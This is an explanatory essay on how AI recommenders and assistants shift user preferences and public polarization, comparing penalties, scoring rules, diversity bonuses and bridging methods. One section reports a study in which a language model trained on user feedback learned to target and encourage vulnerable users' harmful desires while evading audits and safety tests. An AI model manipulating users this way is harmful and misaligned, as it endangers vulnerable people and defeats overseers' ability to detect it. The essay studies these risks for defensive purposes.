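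To demonstrate this, the researchers had programs play a game against their own previous moves. Cooperating lowered a program's immediate reward by 0.5 but raised its next reward by 1. A program trained only on its immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training, programs almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. Each program still learned from immediate rewards, but selection favored those whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

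A short horizon isn't a complete safeguard even without selection. Another simple learning method, also restricted to immediate rewards, kept cooperating in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them, and seeing a topic increased their interest in it. After a few hundred steps, the user base had typically collapsed to a single type. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the user base and users' interests faster. The researchers also tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier moves. This had worked well in the game but failed in the news simulation.

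The simulation shows that a different training procedure can speed up these shifts while the stated goal stays the same. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so it can't show how often real recommenders drive people away.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it. They compared the predicted preferences with the user's initial preferences and with those the same user would develop if recommendations were random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

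Let r(u, x) be the value of item x to someone with preferences u. At each step, the penalized recommender's reward is

r(u_now, x) + ν₁ · r(u_start, x) + ν₂ · r(u_random, x)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each reference. An item scores well only if it would also have appealed to the user before the recommender had any influence, and to the person the user would have become without it.

The test used simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever was easier to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

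| Recommender's goal | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender was the most engaging, but its users would earlier have found its choices worthless. The penalty cut engagement by 30%. The penalized recommender's higher sum is unsurprising, since it was trained on that sum.

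A company would have to estimate these figures, because it can't observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a model of users learned from their past choices. The penalized recommender still scored highest under this model, but the unpenalized long-term recommender received a sum of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. A developer relying on the model would have underestimated the problem. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase the recommender's reward, which may not be true on every real platform.

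### Which version of a person to satisfy

A penalty assumes that somebody has chosen the right reference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that choice with a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In this model, the AI's actions can change a person's reward function, meaning how they evaluate outcomes. The AI counts as influencing a person if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

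In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one +100. Over three steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone yields 0. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

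No single planning horizon removes every bad incentive. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it might encourage clickbait, which brings immediate reward but makes users trust the system less later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Judging the AI by people's final preferences permits almost any manipulation that leaves them satisfied. They consider standard RLHF similar, because annotators rate a response after it may have already persuaded them. Judging by initial preferences can trap people in views they would have outgrown. For example, if someone started out believing conspiracy theories, the system would preserve those beliefs.

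The most cautious objective requires every possible version of a person to do at least as well as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that requirement. The objective could also rule out depolarization, since a committed partisan may object to becoming more moderate, even if the more moderate person would later be glad of the change. Each of the eight objectives either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

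### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Language models can learn to manipulate selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot about harmful desires, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them were gullible or dependent enough to reward encouragement. The model learned to recognize and encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

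An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the manipulation. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced it but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

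The simulated feedback was designed to be exploitable, so these results show what such training can produce, but not how often it does so. A polarization target would create a similar opportunity. In the example with 100 users, the ten most polarized account for a fifth of the total score, and the system could probably identify them from their conversations.

### What each safeguard costs

A developer could measure polarization in a fixed reference population and keep surveying people who stop using the assistant. This removes the reward for driving users away, but only if those who leave keep answering the surveys. Most participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not. If the most polarized people are the most likely to stop answering, the panel develops the same bias as the user base.

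The developer should fix who is in the panel, not what they think. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences about allocating donated kidneys change over time, and for different reasons in different people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled what happens when an assistant keeps pulling its user toward an outdated picture of the user's values. If the values that suit people's circumstances change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind by

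lag = v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly people adapt on their own. With the paper's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the pull. As λ approaches zero, which represents a picture that never changes, the lag grows without limit. The model assumes that every situation has a best set of values and that people move toward it, which is doubtful for political disputes.

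A penalty for departing from a baseline limits how much the system changes people. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose two limits on Δ(t), the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under a baseline policy:

ΣΔ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

The first limit is a total budget, so a 2-point change that lasts 12 months uses as much of it as a 24-point change that lasts one month. The second limit is meant to restrict the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the change, so a sudden jump to just below the cap would pass.

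Kanwal and Tran don't settle which baseline to use or how to handle many users. The limits shouldn't be applied to a population's average opinion, because if half the users moved 10 points left and half moved 10 points right, the average would stay the same and none of the budget would be used. A stable population isn't necessarily healthy either. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that a predictive model can be stable under the changes it causes and still produce severe polarization and unequal errors between groups.

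A baseline penalty is also the same for good arguments and covert persuasion if both lower the score by 5 points. Limits on the methods an AI may use are meant to separate the two, for example by prohibiting false claims, hidden persuasion and worse service for unwanted users. Kanwal and Tran suggest a rule that the AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Such limits allow legitimate persuasion, but somebody has to detect violations, and the experiment with vulnerable users shows how easily a model can hide them.

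It is probably safest to use a population measure only for audits and keep it out of training. But then nothing pushes the system to improve, and the developer learns of harm only after it has begun. Audits can also become a form of training. If a company tests 20 versions of its assistant and always releases the one with the lowest polarization score, it is selecting among them much as population-based training did. Using the audit only to block versions that exceed a set limit would weaken this selection pressure but not remove it.

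### Whether a company may choose the direction

A developer affects public opinion even if it ignores that effect. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rely on a few similar models make similar errors. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat the answer of one assistant that is also right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Newspapers also spread shared errors, but competitors can read them and correct them in public, which they can't do with a private chat.

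On the opposing view, an assistant owes users the best answer to their questions, and no private company has a mandate to decide how citizens should feel about one another. A target for reducing polarization can also conflict with accuracy. If a party's leaders commit a crime, an accurate answer may make people dislike that party more, so a reward for reducing hostility would encourage the assistant to play down the crime.

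The first argument shows that influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that a company may choose its direction. A developer needs less authority to measure and reduce its influence than to aim for a particular level of polarization. Even so, reducing influence isn't neutral, because it protects the opinions people would otherwise have held. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where those opinions reflect discrimination or lead to violence.

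Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to guide users without paternalism. Developers would offer an optional mode, with stated objectives, that serves long-term well-being. The assistant could challenge users but would have to give reasons, and users could overrule it. This is a good answer to harm to users but a weaker one to population-level effects, because the most polarized users may never choose the mode and nobody can consent on behalf of people who don't use the assistant.

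### Who receives the less popular answer

Rewarding diversity raises a question of fairness within the population. Compared with giving everyone A, the best mix under the earlier diversity bonus lowers average approval only slightly. But L's average rating falls from 0.90 to about 0.75, while R's rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

If the system can tell the groups apart, all the variety comes from the answers it gives R, whose members mind the rarer answers less. A member of R loses 0.05 by receiving C instead of B, while a member of L loses 0.30 by receiving C instead of A. Choosing at random who gets the rarer answers for each question would spread the burden more evenly but reduce approval more. For medical or safety questions, it is hard to justify giving anyone a worse answer for the sake of variety.

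Personalization removes this sacrifice by giving each person the answer they prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that averaging imposes the majority's norms. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the average favors directness and serves the other 40% poorly. In the policy example, giving A to L and B to R raises average approval from 0.70 to 0.775, and nobody's rating falls.

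But L and R then never receive the same answer. Personalization may also make manipulation easier. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment with 900 participants in which access to personal data raised GPT-4's odds of winning someone's agreement by more than 80%. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, entrenched values and manipulation, and proposes personalization within safety limits that apply to everyone. Many of Gârbacea's examples concern formality, detail or technical depth, where adapting to the user probably does little harm to other people. The case for personalizing the substance of an answer about a contested policy is weaker.

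### Published rules and legal duties

Developers' written rules mostly limit how a model may influence people, without setting a target for public opinion. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to choose a response as a policy for everyone who might send the same message. It also considers it a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibited the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, including by selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints. A secret polarization target would be hard to reconcile with either document, even if the company rather than the model had chosen it.

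The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these services must assess systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights. They must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks they find, undergo independent audits, and offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling users.

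The Act doesn't define a desirable level of polarization, and it mentions media pluralism but not homogenization. These duties apply to a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. Approved researchers can request data from covered services to study systemic risks, which could help them find out whether an average fell because people changed their minds or because some users left.

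## Choosing an approach by scoring one case in several ways

Whether a company or a regulator sets the objective, someone has to choose a scoring rule, and the rules give different results for the contested local policy question. The table applies each rule to the original figures, with diversity valued at 0.25 per answer. It also includes the product of the two group ratings, which economists call Nash welfare. This product favors equal ratings less strongly than scoring by the lower group rating does.

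| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | What the rule counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | A | Every rating equally |
| Product of group ratings | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.36 | A | Both ratings, with a discount for inequality |
| Pairwise choices | 50% | 75% | 25% | B | How often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly |
| Ratings plus diversity bonus | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.76 | C | Ratings and how rare the answer is |
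| Lower group rating | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | B | Only the less satisfied group |
| Note term, balanced panel | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | A | Approval that viewpoint doesn't explain |
| Payment rule | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.20 | A | Total reported value |

### Why the rules disagree

A has the highest average because L's rating of 0.90 more than makes up for R's 0.50. The payment rule adds up the same ratings, so it also picks A. The payments serve only to keep the raters honest.

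The note term matches the average because the panel is balanced. The scoring model represents A's greater appeal to L as a viewpoint factor of 0.20 but doesn't lower A's note term for it. Under the lower group rating, A scores R's 0.50, however highly L rates it. Both are bridging rules, and Konya and colleagues point out that such methods differ in whether the designer names the groups or infers them from data, and in how they measure the diversity of approval. All three answers exceed the Community Notes threshold of 0.40, so the preference for A appears only when a developer trains a model to maximize the note term.

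*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairwise training tends to favor compromises like B. An answer ranks high if it does fairly well against many alternatives, even if more people prefer another answer when the two are compared directly. Critics of this kind of voting object that it can favor bland answers over distinctive ones.

B's win also depends on C being among the answers. Raters split evenly between A and B, but all of them prefer B to C. If L had 55% of the raters, A would win if C made up less than 10% of the answers in the comparisons, and B would win if C made up more. Adding a few paraphrases of C could therefore change the winner from A to B without changing anyone's opinion. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings.

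C wins only with the diversity bonus, and both groups rate it below B, so the only reason to choose C is the value of variety to the population. Nash learning from human feedback, another method in Halpern and colleagues' survey, selects a mix of answers that raters would not, on average, reject in favor of any other mix. Here any mix of A and B qualifies, but no mix that includes C does, because everyone prefers B to C.

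### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes one number and keeps the others fixed, except that when C's share changes, A and B split the remaining answers equally.

| Rule | Number | Original value | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity bonus | Value of diversity per answer | 0.25 | Below 0.14, from C to A |
| Diversity bonus | Similarity of B and C | 0 | Above 0.33, from C to A |
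| Diversity bonus | C's share of answers so far | 10% | Above 20%, from C to A |
| Lower group rating | R's rating of A | 0.50 | Above 0.65, from B to A |
| Product of group ratings | R's rating of A | 0.50 | Below 0.47, from A to B |
| Average, note term or payment rule | R's rating of A | 0.50 | Below 0.40, from A to B |
| Average approval minus harm | Extra harm to others from A compared with B | 0 | Above 0.05, from A to B |

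The first threshold is the value of diversity above which C overtakes A. C's approval is 0.10 lower than A's. Its share of past answers is 0.35 lower, which makes its bonus larger by 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 times the value of diversity. The threshold is therefore 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14.

Every rule depends on R's rating of A. A wins under all seven rules in the first table if that rating is above 0.65, and B wins under all but the diversity bonus if it is below 0.40. A developer can estimate this rating by asking a random sample of R's members. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average from 30 members would usually be within about 0.07 of the true one, which is close enough to tell 0.50 from 0.65.

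C is the choice most sensitive to how much approval a town should give up for variety, which nobody can measure well, even by surveying ratings. The choice also depends on the similarity scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas still had a median embedding similarity of about 0.7. If every pair among A, B and C had that similarity, C would need a diversity value of about 0.48 to beat A.

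The training method can also change the effective value of diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates how much GRPO weakens a diversity bonus. With groups of eight responses, a value of 0.25 works like 0.11, which is too little for C to beat A. Without a penalty for straying from the starting model, the assistant would settle at about 57% A, 33% B and 10% C, instead of the intended 43%, 33% and 23%. Multiplying the bonus by 7/3 corrects the error for groups of eight, but no multiplier fully corrects it for groups of two or for rewards that multiply quality by diversity.

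A's lead is also fragile if the scoring counts division as a harm, since 0.05 of extra harm would put B ahead. Stray and colleagues measured how months of altered feeds affected polarization, but such a trial can't measure how much harm a single answer does.

### What each approach needs and who decides

| Approach | What it needs | Harms it can register | How people can game it | Who ends up deciding |
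|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare measure | A measurement of each harm and a value for it | Division, sameness and lost knowledge, if someone can measure and price them | Improving the measurement without reducing the harm | Whoever sets the values |
| Mechanism design | A model of participants' incentives, and often payments | None of its own, since the designer supplies the target | Colluding or using several accounts | The designer, then participants through their reports |
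| Bridging | Ratings and a known or inferred line of division | Division, but not sameness or lost knowledge | Withholding approval or faking agreement across groups | Raters, within the groups that the system recognizes |

Ordinary preference data may not contain enough information for a bridging score. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per rater isn't enough to tell whether a population is indifferent or split between strong opposing preferences. In the policy example, half the raters prefer A to B, but a developer would see the same result if nobody cared which answer they received. With two comparisons per rater, a developer can, under some conditions, identify the different types of rater and then train on any social welfare function, but a company that keeps only one anonymous click from each user can't do this.

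Bridging systems also have to withstand organized raters. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggests watching for a sudden fall in one group's publication rate. But the algorithm's estimates of notes' viewpoints can be too inaccurate to show which group an attack has targeted, so the platform would need an independent way to classify notes. Meta published only 6% of proposed notes in its own program. According to Laprevotte, it considered the system too slow and too easily manipulated to expand to more countries. An assistant has an additional difficulty because it can't withhold its answer until enough people have rated it.

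### Combining the approaches

A developer can use a welfare measure as an audit, a bridging score as feedback on contested questions, and a diversity bonus as part of the reward on open-ended tasks. Pooling feedback across audiences can keep each company's model from learning only from that company's users. The evidence for these approaches comes from separate studies.

The trial by Stray and colleagues is a partial model for the audit, because they also checked whether feeds that reduced polarization affected well-being or news knowledge. The trial tested changes to social media feeds, so an assistant would need its own.

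Bridging feedback already has a role in a working system, through CN Grok's extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of published notes by 86%, and that 42% of posts with a published note have no human-written proposal. These results don't show how much that training contributed. X prohibits using its API or content to train foundation or frontier models, so other developers would probably have to collect their own ratings from opposed groups.

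Advice on local policy would also be a harder test than correcting posts. Li and Bakker's AI writer, which had no such training, outperformed human writers most on health, medicine and conspiracy theories, where good sources often settle the matter. Its advantage was smaller among raters with more extreme viewpoints, whose approval matters most to a bridging system.

Diversity bonuses have stronger experimental support, but the experiments measured samples of models' answers, not what users went on to write. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model was rated 905 on a creative-writing test after training with DARLING, compared with 659 after training on quality alone. Adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did not give the ordinary models the same combination of quality and variety.

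Where a good survey exists, a developer can also train a model to express opinions in the same proportions as people do, without having to put a value on diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tested this on survey questions from many countries. The untrained model's squared error was 0.20. Training with GRPO on two samples per question raised it to 0.49 because the model collapsed onto the majority answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

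A diversity bonus can still reward the wrong kind of variety. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared six language models with teachers and professional curriculum writers on mathematics problems and essay feedback. They labeled each item by the work it required of the student, such as calculating a value or analyzing a mistake. Prompting for varied responses and further training on human-written examples raised diversity scores, but mostly by changing surface features, and the range of work required of students did not broaden. Teachers asked for mechanical corrections in 48% of their comments, and the models did so even more often. A diversity measure for teaching materials should therefore count kinds of student work as well as differences in wording.

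The evidence for pooling comes from simulated feedback. Törnberg and colleagues found that pooling nearly eliminated disagreement between two copies of one very small model. Without pooling, disagreement rose from 20.6% to 32.9% of questions as the number of simulated users rating each training question grew from 10 to 50, so collecting more feedback from a one-sided audience can make the problem worse. They also stress that pooling doesn't settle whose preferences define the shared target. They want public participation and independent oversight to decide that, rather than market share by default.

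### When to leave the reward alone

If the harm is that people's work becomes too similar, changing how they use the assistant may work better than changing its reward. People's work stayed more varied when the AI supplied only short ideas or when several models and personas shared the task. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* adds that with some mixtures, diversity was highest when only part of the population used AI, which is a reason not to turn such a tool on for everyone by default. The experiments used interfaces with fixed stages for ideas, drafts and final texts, so the results may not apply to free conversation.

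Dong and Yakura suggest another inexpensive change, letting people who speak English as a second language work with AI in their native language. In their data, the metaphors these writers produced in their native language tended to be more varied, although the evidence was not conclusive.

Lost knowledge may also call for a different interface, such as one where the assistant offers to turn a solved problem into a public post, with the user's approval. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better sharing raises welfare without making anyone's advice less accurate. Neither a bridging score nor a diversity bonus would encourage this sharing.

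### A decision procedure for a developer

1. Compare people's finished work, opinions or knowledge with and without the assistant. If there is no meaningful effect on the population, leave the reward alone.
2. If there is one, try a different interface or a mixture of models first, and measure again.
3. Keep diversity bonuses and bridging scores away from questions with a correct answer and from safety advice. Train for accuracy there.
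4. For other tasks, score a sample of real questions under several rules and vary the uncertain numbers. If a plausible change in a number reverses the choice, use that measure for audits and keep it out of the reward.
5. On open-ended tasks, base any diversity bonus on differences that matter for the task, and credit each response with its own contribution to the group.
6. On contested questions, pool or balance the feedback, collect at least two judgments from each rater, and check whether another way of dividing the raters changes the result.
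7. Test the new objective on whole communities if possible. Publish the weights and who chose them, and keep surveying people who stop using the assistant.

In the policy example, step 4 rules out training toward C unless someone with the authority to decide has judged that variety is worth more than 0.14 per answer. The assistant could show A, B and C together and let residents compare them. If it can give only one answer, the choice between A and B depends on how much R's dissatisfaction should count against L's enthusiasm. The town's residents have a better claim to decide that than the developer.
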